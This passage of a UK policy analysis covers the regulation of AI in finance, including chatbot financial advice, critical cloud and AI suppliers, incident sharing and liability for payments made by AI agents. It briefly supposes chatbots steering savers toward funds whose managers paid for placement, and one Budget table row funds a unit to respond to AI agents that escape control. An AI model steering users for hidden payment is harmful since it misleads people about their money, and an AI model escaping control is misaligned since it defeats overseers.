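Mills also expects AI to change how firms work, how they compete and how criminals attack them. On competition, he warns that whoever controls the assistant may decide which products customers see and in what order. If AI companies start to earn money from referrals or paid placement, the saver's three funds could be the ones whose managers paid most to appear, and she might have no way of knowing.

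The review has seven main recommendations for the FCA:

| Recommendation | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| 1. Secure and adapt the perimeter | Review the use and effects of general-purpose models |
| 2. Strengthen coordination | Work more closely with other regulators at home and abroad, and plan for AI incidents |
| 3. Monitor the move to autonomous AI | Explain how the Consumer Duty and senior managers regime apply as AI does more |
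| 4. Scale up the AI Lab | Build the FCA's own ability to assess AI models |
| 5. Lay foundations for agents | Set expectations on identity, consent and liability |
| 6. Supervise with AI | Look for emerging harm across many firms at once |
| 7. Develop a public-interest service | Give people trusted financial guidance that uses AI |

The seventh is directly relevant to the advice gap. A public service could answer many of the saver's questions without selling her anything, but someone would have to fund it and keep it good enough to compete with ChatGPT.

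The first is nearly the same as the champions' recommendation 2, which they published eight days later and supported with Mills's figures. Mills's version is more detailed. He wants the FCA to study how people use chatbots for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and how this affects competition, innovation and growth. Lawyers would examine how the rules on advice, financial promotions and arranging deals apply to a continuous conversation. The FCA would then choose between changing its guidance, recommending a new regulatory perimeter to the government, and leaving things as they are. The champions added political support and a specific concern about unfair competition with regulated firms.

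In the longer term, Mills wants the FCA to consider asking for direct powers under the Designated Activities Regime and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. The regime lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under regulation without requiring companies to get full authorisation. The Competition and Markets Authority enforces the Act.

### Whether the perimeter review has begun

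Mills proposed a timetable of three to six months, which ends on 6 January 2027. He is inconsistent about whether the FCA should finish the review in that time or only conduct it, though at one point he asks for it to be "finalised".

He asked the FCA only to "consider" a review and left the decision to its Board and executives. Some readers interpreted this as a promise. A&O Shearman told clients that the FCA "will review" the perimeter within three to six months, and the Investment Association, which represents fund managers, praised the FCA's "commitment to secure the perimeter", according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*.

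The FCA has been noticeably less enthusiastic. *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* (Hughes, 2026) reported on 2 September that peers had challenged the regulator over whether to bring such platforms within its remit. Eight days later, the FCA was still only considering a review, according to *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* (Hughes, 2026).

The FCA gave its fullest response on 19 October in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. EconoTimes reported that the FCA was incorporating six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work, but did not identify the seventh. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA: Boundary between regulated and unregulated AI financial advice becoming blurred* (2026), Rusu said the answer on the regulatory perimeter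 was "not simply to expand our remit, but to make the existing boundary clear". She asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" but set no deadline.

Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, went further and said the FCA would not advocate a change in the law on AI (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). She seems to have ruled out one of the three possible outcomes, recommending a new perimeter to the government, before anyone had gathered the evidence. The FCA could still carry out a review, and Mills thought that guidance could bring early clarity without legislation.

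By early December 2026 the FCA does not appear to have announced a review with a scope and a timetable. Its surveys would be useful material for one, but two surveys and a request for disclaimers are much less than the comprehensive review the champions asked for, and they do not cover competition. The FCA's share of recommendation 2 therefore remains at the first stage, "recommended". If the FCA has not announced a review by the end of January, the champions should ask it publicly whether it intends to do one.

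### The choices for ministers and regulators

After a review, the authorities could regulate chatbot providers, loosen the rules for banks, require disclosure, or leave the regulatory boundary unchanged. They could also combine some of these.

Regulating chatbot providers would give savers the same rights wherever they got a recommendation. It would also remove the incentive for companies to make their products more general, which they can currently do to avoid the duties of an adviser. International Adviser reported that PIMFA, the trade body for wealth managers and financial advisers, wants any change to maintain a level playing field for regulated firms.

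An AI company facing an adviser's full obligations might block financial questions from British users, and would lose little revenue by doing so. People who could never afford an adviser would then lose the chatbot's help. The FCA would also struggle to enforce its rules against models that people can download and run themselves.

Banks, including the champions' employers, would gain from curbs on chatbots, and the gain could extend beyond the market for advice. If savers moved the £300 billion in low-interest accounts and earned three percentage points more, they would receive an extra £9 billion a year, largely at the expense of the banks that hold the money. A chatbot that repeatedly prompts people to switch accounts threatens that income. Moving cash between savings accounts needs no regulated investment advice and carries little risk, so any new rules should leave chatbots free to help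 with it.

The second option is to let banks tell savers more. A bank already has the saver's financial records and is responsible for what it tells her, and she can complain to the Ombudsman. If the bank's assistant gave her a useful answer, she might not go elsewhere. Targeted support is a cautious step in this direction. Investment Week's *FCA’s AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026) reports that wealth and advice firms welcomed the parts of the Mills Review on cheaper advice and new forms of guidance.

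However, banks have products to sell. The rules on suitability exist partly because firms have recommended what paid them best, and an AI assistant could do the same to a million customers in a week. Grice reported that Rusu had criticised some regulated firms for AI that met no defined need, excluded vulnerable consumers or promised more than it could do. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, a company that studies investors' behaviour, doubts that "a plausible-sounding chatbot" for everyone would close the advice gap, because good advice depends on understanding the client. That objection applies equally to banks' chatbots.

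Compulsory disclosure is cheaper and keeps the help available. It also addresses the FCA's finding that many people don't know they are unprotected. But a warning does not get anyone's money back, and it may not change much behaviour, since the July survey found that some people already know AI makes mistakes and would rely on it anyway. The FCA can currently only ask AI companies for disclaimers. To require them, the authorities would have to use other powers, perhaps through the Designated Activities Regime.

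The FCA seems to prefer leaving the boundary where it is. It argued in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that "legislation will never keep up", though it accepted that some areas would still need detailed rules. There is a decent case for waiting, because nobody has shown that chatbots leave savers worse off on average, and any new rule might soon need revising if more people start using agents that move money for them.

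However, evidence of harm may not reach the FCA on its own. When a bank gives bad advice, customers complain, the Ombudsman publishes figures and the FCA notices a pattern. Someone who loses money after following a chatbot's advice has no official body to complain to, so the loss isn't recorded. If the FCA wants evidence before it acts, it has to collect it, which is the best argument for doing the review now.

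Disclosure combined with a narrow rule seems the most sensible of these choices. The rule could apply when an AI company is paid to steer people towards particular financial products, because the company would then have a conflict of interest that users can't see and could hardly claim to offer a neutral general tool. This rule would not affect ordinary questions and would give banks less of a windfall. Mills's proposal for graduated tools aimed at specific activities would allow for it. The full duties of an adviser could wait until there is better evidence on the quality of chatbots' answers.

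### Whether voluntary wording could work

Under the champions' recommendation 3, firms would use the "simple, consistent form of words" voluntarily, which is more modest than compulsory disclosure. No wording appears to have been agreed by early December, so this too is still a recommendation.

The label has an obvious weakness, since the firms most likely to adopt it are those whose customers already have protection. The saver would see it in her bank's app but not in the chatbot. For the label to help her there, she would have to remember it and notice that it was missing, and people are bad at noticing things that are missing. If half of chatbot users had seen the label, half of those remembered it and half of those noticed its absence, it would help one in eight users.

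Fraudsters could also copy the label, since a sentence is easy to paste into a fake investment site. It would need to link to the FCA's register of authorised firms, and customers would need to check it there.

A simple label would also be hard to make accurate, because a customer's rights differ between guidance, targeted support and full advice, even within one bank. A label that covered all three would have to be vague about compensation to stay simple. The industry could reasonably settle for stating whether the customer can take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman, which matters in most cases.

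Rusu's request for disclaimers would fill the larger gap, because it is aimed at the AI companies. They have some reasons to agree, since a disclaimer costs almost nothing, supports their position that they are not giving regulated advice, and may delay stricter rules. Those are also reasons to be suspicious of a weak disclaimer. "This is not financial advice" would protect the company, but a user who has just received a personal list of funds may ignore it. A warning such as "If you lose money by following this answer, you cannot complain to the Financial Ombudsman" would be more useful, especially next to the recommendation rather than in the terms of service.

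The FCA could test this cheaply. It already has a scenario in which 40% of people gave the right answer about recourse, and it could show this to three new groups: one with no label, one with the industry's wording and one with a plain warning from the chatbot. It should also ask what people would do next, since people who know the rules may not act on them. If the industry's wording made no difference to people using chatbots, the champions would have good grounds to ask ministers for a compulsory version.

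## Reliance on outside AI and cloud suppliers

The companies that make general-purpose chatbots compete with banks for customers' attention, but they also sell AI to banks, often through the large cloud companies that rent out the computers it runs on. Recommendations 4 to 6 concern these suppliers. Rees and Dhawan want the authorities to supervise the most important suppliers, firms to share what they learn when AI goes wrong, and the industry to set up AI assurance, meaning independent checks of AI systems and suppliers against agreed standards. They also suggest that the government explain how much AI it wants Britain to control for itself.

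### How one supplier's failure spreads

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business in Virginia disrupted apps and websites around the world. Customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, which all belong to Dhawan's employer, had trouble reaching their accounts, although nothing had broken at the banks.

A bank can try to avoid this by using several suppliers, but it may not know what those suppliers depend on. Suppose it buys fraud detection from one software company and a customer assistant from another. If both companies use the same cloud service or AI model, that service or model is a single point of failure for both products. The bank's competitors may also depend on it without knowing.

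AI can also fail without an outage. If a supplier updates a model and the new version misreads handwritten dates, the service stays up, but hundreds of firms start making the same mistake at once, and each could take weeks to notice.

Firms plan for a supplier's failure, but a plan that works for one firm may not work for all of them at once. Suppose three cloud providers each serve 40 banks and have room for four more. Each bank can sensibly plan to move to another provider in an emergency. But if one provider fails, 40 banks will need a new provider, and the other two will have room for only eight. No bank could discover this from its own plan, because it can't see the other 39 banks' plans.

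Replacing an AI model is harder than moving data. Two models may treat the same complaint or loan application differently, so a bank has to test the substitute before relying on it. Keeping a tested substitute ready costs money every year. The bank will compare that cost with its own likely losses from an outage, but not with the losses of shops that can't take payments during one. A small bank also has little hope of persuading a company the size of Microsoft to open its systems for inspection.

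In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 40% of respondents rated critical dependencies on suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected them to be one in the next one to three years (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

### How the Treasury designates a supplier

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring shared suppliers in 2017 and concluded in 2021 that the growing reliance on a few of them could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight. Parliament created the legal framework in 2023, and the regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025. But the rules apply only to suppliers that the Treasury has designated as critical third parties, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains. The Treasury designated none for the first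 18 months, which is why MPs were complaining about delay.

Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption in the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and how many firms, and what types, use them.

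Under this test, what customers use a service for matters more than how many customers it has. A company whose AI drafts marketing emails for 300 banks would probably not meet the test, because the banks could manage without the service for a week. A company whose AI screens payments for fraud at the five largest banks might meet it, because millions of payments could stop if the service failed.

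HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) sets out the usual steps:

1. The FCA, the PRA and the Bank recommend a supplier. The Treasury can also act without a recommendation.
2. The Treasury writes to the supplier, which usually has three months to make its case, and consults the regulators.
3. The Treasury weighs the evidence and decides, normally within another three months.
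4. If it decides to designate, it makes regulations that name the company. Parliament neither debates nor approves them.
5. The regulators' rules apply to the supplier from the date in the regulations.

The regulators can later recommend removing a supplier that has become less important.

### What designation changes

A designated supplier must identify and manage risks to its critical services and keep the regulators and its customers informed, particularly during a major incident. It must also follow six fundamental rules. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares these to the high-level principles for regulated firms. The supplier must also run resilience tests and assess itself regularly, Tech Monitor reports.

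The three regulators oversee these suppliers jointly. They can make rules for them, demand information and take enforcement action, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. They can also call for reports from outside experts. The law allows them to stop a supplier from serving financial firms, but they seem unlikely to do this to Amazon, because it would hurt the banks before it hurt Amazon.

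The regulators' powers cover only the resilience of the services a supplier provides to the financial sector. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that designation is not the same as authorisation, and each bank still has to check its suppliers and plan for their failure. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the Treasury told MPs that designation implies no judgement about a service's quality, security or reliability. A bank would therefore be wrong to choose a supplier because it is designated.

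Designation also doesn't reduce concentration, since Amazon can become more reliable under supervision and still have just as many banks as customers. The legal test focuses on failure and disruption, so it fits an outage better than a model that keeps running but gives worse answers. A lawyer could probably argue that bad answers are a failure of the service, but the regulators would be wise to settle the question before a case arises.

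On 24 November the regulators asked for views on how to recover the cost of supervising cloud providers, with responses due by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Regulated firms normally fund the regulators through fees. If designated suppliers pay fees for this oversight, they may raise their prices, so banks could still end up paying for it.

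### What recommendation 4 added

The champions asked the Treasury and the regulators to speed up this regime and to assess critical AI and cloud providers under it. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* confirms that the first four designations, of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle businesses, were announced by ministers on 10 July and took effect on 13 July, the day before the plan came out.

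On 17 November the Treasury designated another five companies, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock runs Aladdin, a platform that other financial institutions use to manage investments, and Bloomberg supplies market data. The other three are Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, whose software helps firms process payments or trades.

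The Treasury's six-month timetable suggests that neither round began with the champions. Counting back from 10 July gives early January, shortly before their appointment, and counting back from 17 November gives mid-May, two months before they published their plan. Individual cases can move faster, and officials were helping with the plan during the spring, so the champions may have had some influence in private. But the Treasury had already promised in April to make its first decisions by the end of the year.

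The champions' more distinctive request was for an assessment of AI providers, and there has been much less visible progress on it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine designated companies. Google develops leading models, and Microsoft and Amazon also make some, but the Treasury designates a particular legal entity and then tells it which of its services count as critical. The list of names therefore doesn't show whether the regulators' oversight covers the AI models that banks rent through these companies' clouds.

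Banks can use Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud. If Claude becomes unavailable because Amazon's computers have failed, the regulators can raise the problem with Amazon, which they oversee. But if an update changes Claude's answers, they need to ask Anthropic, and this regime gives them no power over that company.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the Treasury has assessed any AI developer. If it decides against designating a company, it sends the company a letter and the process ends there. An assessment that is still under way may not be public either. HSF Kramer reported that Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, welcomed the July designations and suggested that ministers might eventually have to bring individual AI companies into the regime.

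There was a reasonable case for starting with cloud companies. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) reports that the three largest cloud providers accounted for 73% of the relationships firms reported with cloud providers in 2024, while the three largest model providers accounted for 44% of those with model providers. A bank may also find it easier to go without AI for a day than without the computers that hold its accounts.

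Waiting is also risky, because the process takes about six months and banks may build a model into important services in less time. Minister Rachel Blake told MPs in a letter that the government intends to keep the list short, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). That is sensible, but the Treasury could still say publicly what kind of use would trigger an assessment of an AI developer, so that banks and developers know what to expect.

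Recommendation 4 therefore remained at the "begun" stage in December 2026, with the AI half of the request still open.

### A shared check on AI suppliers

Designation will cover only a few suppliers, while banks and insurers buy AI from hundreds. In the 2026 survey, 77% of firms said they had deep knowledge of the AI they had built themselves, about three times the share that said so of the AI they had bought. Applying model risk management to suppliers' models was the most common governance difficulty, chosen by 54%.

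Each firm currently sends an AI supplier its own questionnaire and does its own checks. Under recommendation 6, a qualified assessor would examine the supplier once, against agreed standards on matters such as transparency, cybersecurity, reliability and data protection, and issue a certificate that any firm could use. The scheme would be voluntary and run by the industry, possibly with help from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. Regulators might later accept a certificate as evidence that a firm had done its basic checks.

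The idea predates the plan. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) lists minimum standards for outside AI providers among the proposals from meetings the Bank held with firms in late 2025.

Rees and Dhawan compare their scheme to SOC 2, an audit common among software companies. In a SOC 2 audit, an independent accountant examines a company's controls against published criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Customers read the report instead of each sending in their own auditors.

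A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion rather than a certification, and it lists any exceptions so that the customer can decide whether they matter. It usually also lists things that customers must do themselves, such as removing the accounts of employees who leave. The AI scheme should copy both features.

The comparison is weaker for the model itself. An auditor can check whether a company encrypts its data, and the answer is the same for every customer, but a model's reliability depends on the task. A model might summarise complaints well but estimate the value of a damaged roof badly. The supplier may also replace it three months after the audit. A certificate could be strong evidence of how a supplier runs its business and tests its models, but much weaker evidence of whether a particular bank should use one for a particular job.

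Firms would still have to do some checks themselves, which limits how much time a shared scheme can save. Suppose 200 firms use the same five AI suppliers, and each firm spends 120 hours assessing each supplier. Under a shared scheme, an assessor would spend 1,000 hours on each supplier. Each firm would then spend 60 hours per supplier reading the certificate, testing the system on its own customers' cases, checking what data it will send to the supplier and planning for an outage.

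| | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Separate assessments | 200 firms × 5 suppliers × 120 hours | 120,000 |
| Shared assessments | 5 suppliers × 1,000 hours | 5,000 |
| Checks that firms must still make | 200 firms × 5 suppliers × 60 hours | 60,000 |
| Saving | 120,000 − 5,000 − 60,000 | 55,000 |

The scheme's actual saving is 46%, which is well worth having. Comparing only the first two rows would overstate it as 96%. If the assessors had to repeat their work every quarter because the models kept changing, the saving would fall to 40,000 hours, or a third.

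With these numbers, a shared assessment saves time only if at least 17 of the supplier's customers join the scheme. The champions don't suggest who should pay for assessments before enough firms have joined.

#### One mistake in a shared certificate

Suppose 30 firms use a model with a hidden flaw, and each firm's own check has a 10% chance of finding it. On average, three firms find the flaw and 27 don't. If the checks are independent, the chance that all 30 miss it is only about 4%.

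A specialist assessor has a much better chance of finding the flaw, at 80%. If all 30 firms rely on the assessor alone, the average number that miss the flaw falls from 27 to six, but the chance that they all miss it rises from 4% to 20%.

Any single firm should prefer the specialist, but the Bank of England has more reason to hesitate because it worries most about many firms failing at once. The example makes the scheme look a little worse than it should, because firms that send similar questionnaires to the same supplier don't really make independent checks. It also overstates the benefit of separate checks, because the three firms that find the flaw may not tell the other 27.

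Investors had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when many relied on the same few agencies to rate mortgage securities. The companies selling the securities paid for the ratings. Suppliers normally pay for SOC 2 audits too, and an assessor who depends on fees from AI companies has a reason to be lenient. Having several assessors, changing them every few years and publishing their mistakes would help. So would certificates that lapse when the supplier makes a major change to the model.

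The scheme could also strengthen the largest suppliers. At £150 an hour, a 1,000-hour assessment costs £150,000. Microsoft could easily afford that, but it might put a ten-person start-up out of business. The champions also want banks to buy more from young British AI companies elsewhere in the plan, so they should have suggested a cheaper assessment for small suppliers.

Recommendation 6 has been made, but no later progress can be confirmed. Some drafting may have begun, since industry groups can do a good deal of work before announcing anything. A published draft standard, with a named body responsible for it, would be the first solid evidence of progress.

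### Sharing incidents and near misses

In recommendation 5, the champions propose an industry-wide repository of AI incidents and near misses that would not name any firm. They cite the way firms already share information about cyberattacks.

For example, a bank might use an AI system to summarise complaints. After the supplier updates the model, the summaries stop mentioning that some customers have recently been bereaved. An employee notices on the second day, before any customer has received an insensitive reply. The bank could record the model version, the kind of information that went missing, how the employee noticed and what fixed it. If it shared this record, another bank using the same model could check its own summaries that afternoon.

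No customer suffered, so without the repository probably nobody outside the first bank would hear about it. Near misses are useful because they are much more common than disasters and reveal many of the same weaknesses.

The bank still has several reasons to keep quiet. A supervisor might read the entry and ask questions. A customer's lawyer might demand it in a later dispute. The contract with the supplier might forbid disclosure, and criminals might exploit a security weakness that hasn't been patched. Even if none of this happens, the bank has to write the entry, while its competitors get most of the benefit.

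Removing the bank's name may not hide its identity. In the 2026 survey, the ten firms with the most AI systems had 43% of all the systems reported, so people in the industry could often guess which firm had an unusual one. The repository could delay entries, group similar ones and leave out identifying details, though each of these changes would make an entry less useful.

American aviation has a better solution. Pilots report mistakes to a scheme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report within ten days. The champions propose nothing like this. The FCA and the PRA could at least promise not to use the repository to find firms to punish, while remaining free to act on serious harm they learn about in other ways.

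The champions would also include unintended positive consequences in the repository, such as a system that turns out to catch a kind of fraud it wasn't designed for. Firms would share these stories more readily than near misses, and if successes far outnumbered near misses, the repository would be little more than advertising.

Firms will still have to tell the regulators about serious incidents. New rules on reporting operational incidents and outside suppliers come into force on 18 March 2027, according to HSF Kramer. They will give the regulators a better view of which suppliers firms depend on and help them identify candidates for designation. Unlike those reports, the repository would be open to other firms and would include events too minor to report to the regulators. If a supplier's outage stopped payments, a firm would report it to the regulators, and it might later appear in the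 repository. The complaint summaries would probably appear only in the repository.

Recommendation 5, like the assurance scheme, can't be confirmed to have moved past the recommendation stage. If a repository does open, the number of entries would be a poor measure of its success. It would be better to count how often a firm changed something because of another firm's entry.

### Mythos and access to the strongest models

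The plan's only named example of a frontier AI risk is Mythos, the Anthropic model whose ability to find software weaknesses alarmed the authorities in April. Such a model can help a bank's defenders as well as its attackers, but defenders may find weaknesses faster than they can fix them. If the model finds 400 weaknesses and the bank's engineers can safely fix 50 a week, the repairs will take eight weeks. During that time, an attacker with a similar model needs only one weakness that is still open. Rushing the repairs can cause outages.

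Banks also use a lot of the same software as each other and other industries, so one newly found weakness may affect all of them. According to HSF Kramer, the Financial Policy Committee judged in July that recent advances in frontier AI had increased the cyber and operational risks to financial stability. The committee saw this as another reason to get the critical third party regime working.

Rees and Dhawan responded by suggesting a cross-sector AI Risk and Resilience Taskforce. The Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would consider setting it up with the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. It would map how sectors such as finance, energy, telecoms and cloud computing depend on one another, then test plans for disruptions that hit several at once. If attackers disabled a mobile network,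 for instance, a bank's systems might still work, but its customers couldn't receive the security codes they need to log in.

Finance already has its own forum and exercises, so the taskforce would add most in work that crosses sectors. It could become one more committee with the same members as the others, and the champions sensibly allow for an existing group to do the work. The taskforce is not one of the ten recommendations, so ministers never formally accepted it.

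#### When a foreign government controls access

Banks that use frontier models to defend themselves depend on access to those models. In June 2026 President Donald Trump banned foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced Claude models, citing security risks, and Downing Street lobbied for a British exemption, according to Ingham (2026) in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*. Koopman (2026) reported in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* that White House officials had signalled there was "zero chance" of an exemption.

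In September there were reports that the British government's own testers, the AI Security Institute, would not get new OpenAI and Anthropic models to test, as Kelly (2026) described in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By 11 October the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models, according to newspaper reports cited by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

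That reversal helps the government understand the models, but it doesn't give banks permission to use them. Some firms evidently have access to advanced models, since the Bank of England set up a forum for such firms in July. It is not clear how many of them are British banks or which models they can use. If only a few large banks have access, smaller ones will depend on how quickly the forum's members share their findings.

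The ban also exposed a gap in the plan, which came out a month later without mentioning the ban. An AI supplier can have excellent backups and pass every resilience test, but still have to cut off its British customers if its own government orders it to. Designation would give British regulators more information about that danger, but no way to prevent it. The champions' closest proposal to a remedy is AI trade partnerships with friendly countries. Such an agreement would be valuable if it guaranteed notice before any cut-off, so that banks had time to switch suppliers.

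### The case for and against British AI

Supporters of "sovereign AI" usually want Britain to own or control more of the models, computers and chips it relies on. The champions want the government to explain what mix of domestic and foreign technology it is aiming for. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* presents British infrastructure as an extra choice that would reduce dependence on the large American cloud companies, and it rejects protectionism and compulsory use of particular technologies. The champions also want switching between providers to be easier and financial firms to have incentives to work with British start-ups.

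The argument for domestic capacity became much stronger in June. A British supplier running a model in Britain would be less exposed to US government decisions, and even a modest alternative might help banks negotiate with American companies. AI minister Kanishka Narayan argued in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that the country "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

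The trade association techUK replied in a November report that financial services "don't need to own the tech stack to be sovereign", as Wraight reported. It argued that capability, control and choice matter more than ownership. Some of techUK's members are American technology companies that would lose business to British rivals, but its argument is good. British ownership doesn't prevent a fire or a bad software update. If every bank moved to one British provider, the country would replace several points of failure with one. A British data centre that uses American chips would also still depend partly on America.

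The other objection is that frontier models are extremely expensive to develop, and a British one that lagged behind would be of little use to a bank trying to find weaknesses in its systems before attackers with a better model did. The gap matters less for routine work. During an interruption, a bank could run a freely downloadable model on computers in Britain to read documents or draft replies.

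Ministers have funded domestic technology without settling on a strategy. In June the Starmer government announced £1.1 billion for the chip industry and a strategy for British-controlled computing power, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). On 11 November the government's Sovereign AI programme and the state-owned British Business Bank announced an investment in Fractile, an AI chip company based in Bristol and London, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026).

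The £700 million package that the press reported alongside the champions' reappointment in November was about a month old by then. Chancellor John Healey had included it in his Budget on 28 October. The main items, as listed by HM Treasury and by Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, were:

| Purpose | £ million |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a new laboratory | 165 |
| AI Security Institute | 120 |
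| Centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy | 70 |
| National Cyber Shield, using AI agents for defence | 60 |
| Sovereign AI Fund, to invest in British AI companies | 60 |
| Unit to detect and respond to AI agents that escape control | 40 |
| Cybersecurity in public services | 24 |

None of these items is specifically for finance, though banks should benefit from better model testing and from the centre that looks for weaknesses. That centre would do some of what the champions wanted from their taskforce, but finding software faults is different from mapping which sectors would fail together. A fortnight before the Budget, Rees had described the £500 million fund as too small. The £60 million for British companies adds 12% to it.

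Being able to switch suppliers probably helps banks more than having a British supplier, because it also helps with failures unrelated to foreign governments. A bank could test how well prepared it is by moving one important system to the backup model on an ordinary weekday. If several large banks did this on the same day, the Bank of England would also learn whether the backup suppliers had enough capacity for all of them.

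## Payments made by AI agents

Banks have less say over the AI agents their customers use to shop and pay than over the suppliers they depend on. Recommendation 10 calls for a "trust framework" for agentic payments, which an AI agent starts on behalf of a person or firm. The framework would consist of rules on liability and disputes, identity checks called "Know Your Agent", and technical standards that let machines confirm each other's authority to pay.

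Rees and Dhawan chose payments as a near-term stand-in for other autonomous systems, although payments are not among the four priorities in their terms of reference. In the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, they report that firms were unsure about liability and consent, and worried about fraud.

### From instruction to settlement

When a customer asks an agent to buy a flight, the purchase goes through several hands:

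1. The customer links a card or bank account to the agent, then tells it what to buy and how much it may spend.
2. The agent compares flights and chooses one. Software has no legal standing of its own, so any duty to the customer falls on the agent's developer.
3. The agent sends the order to the merchant, in this case an airline, with the payment details. For a card, these are usually a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent.
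4. For a card payment, the airline's payment processor sends a request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the customer's bank. For a bank transfer, an open-banking provider asks the bank to send the money. TrueLayer, for example, is a regulated company that can start payments from customers' accounts with their permission.
5. The bank approves or refuses. A transfer normally reaches the airline within seconds. Card money usually takes a day or more, and the network's rules give the bank a way to reclaim it.

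One company can play two of these parts, for instance when an airline supplies the agent itself.

Whether a developer needs authorisation depends on what its system does. Addleshaw Goddard suggest that the developer may not need it if the system only stores payment details or passes them to merchants, but might if the system starts payments or holds customers' money. The FCA warned in November that a business can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). Customers of an unregulated developer, like users of general-purpose chatbots, cannot take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman.

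### What counts as consent

Under regulation 67 of the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. Payment Expert's *Fintech a “critical driver” of UK’s G7 AI goal* (2026) describes this as consent to the specific transaction, but the regulation also accepts consent to a series of payments, which is how subscriptions work. Unlike a subscriber, someone who asks an AI agent to shop for them may not know who will take the money or roughly how much.

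The regulation also requires the customer to give consent in the form agreed with her bank, so it matters who holds the record of her spending limit. If she set a £200 limit with the bank, a payment of £220 is outside her consent. If she only typed the limit into a chat with the agent, the bank never saw it and could argue that she had agreed to treat any payment made with the agent's token as her own.

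*What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month. The user has not specifically authorised any one purchase, so it is hard to tell which purchases are unauthorised.

### A flight for under £200

Suppose a customer tells her AI agent to buy a flight for under £200. The agent might pay a genuine airline £220, perhaps because it left out the baggage fee, or it might pay £180 to a fraudulent site that imitates an airline.

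| What happened | Paid by card | Paid by bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| £220 to a real airline; the bank held the £200 limit | The bank should refund her | The bank should refund her |
| £220 to a real airline; only the agent knew the limit | Unclear; she probably bears the loss unless the developer compensates her | Unclear; she probably bears the loss unless the developer compensates her |
| £180 to a fake airline | The card provider will probably refund her | Unclear; the bank may refund her, less up to £100 |

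The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next working day. It can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent with her security details, and it might argue that giving an AI agent her password counts as gross negligence.

These rules treat a payment as either wholly authorised or wholly unauthorised, so they work badly for the £220 flight. The customer has lost £20, but the bank would have to refund £220. She would then have a free flight unless the airline, which did nothing wrong, cancelled the ticket.

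If the payment counts as authorised, her options are weaker. Another rule lets people reclaim a card payment if they did not agree the exact amount in advance and it was more than they could reasonably have expected. An extra £20 may not be enough to qualify, and the bank could argue that the agent agreed the exact price for her at the checkout. She could also claim the £20 from the developer for careless service, but few people would bother.

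Card customers have better protection against the fake airline. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes a credit card provider jointly liable for a seller's misrepresentation or breach of contract when the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. But this protection depends on a direct link between the customer, the card provider and the seller. If the agent's developer took her money and then paid the seller itself, that might break the link. Debit card customers can ask their bank for a chargeback, a refund under the card network's rules.

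Bank transfers have a separate scheme for authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending them money. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. Banks may deduct an excess of up to £100 unless the customer is vulnerable, so she might get back only £80 of her £180. Her bank could also argue that the scheme does not cover her at all, because it protects consumers whom a criminal has deceived, and here the criminal deceived a piece of software. If the bank also argued that the payment was authorised, and both arguments succeeded, she would lose the full £180.

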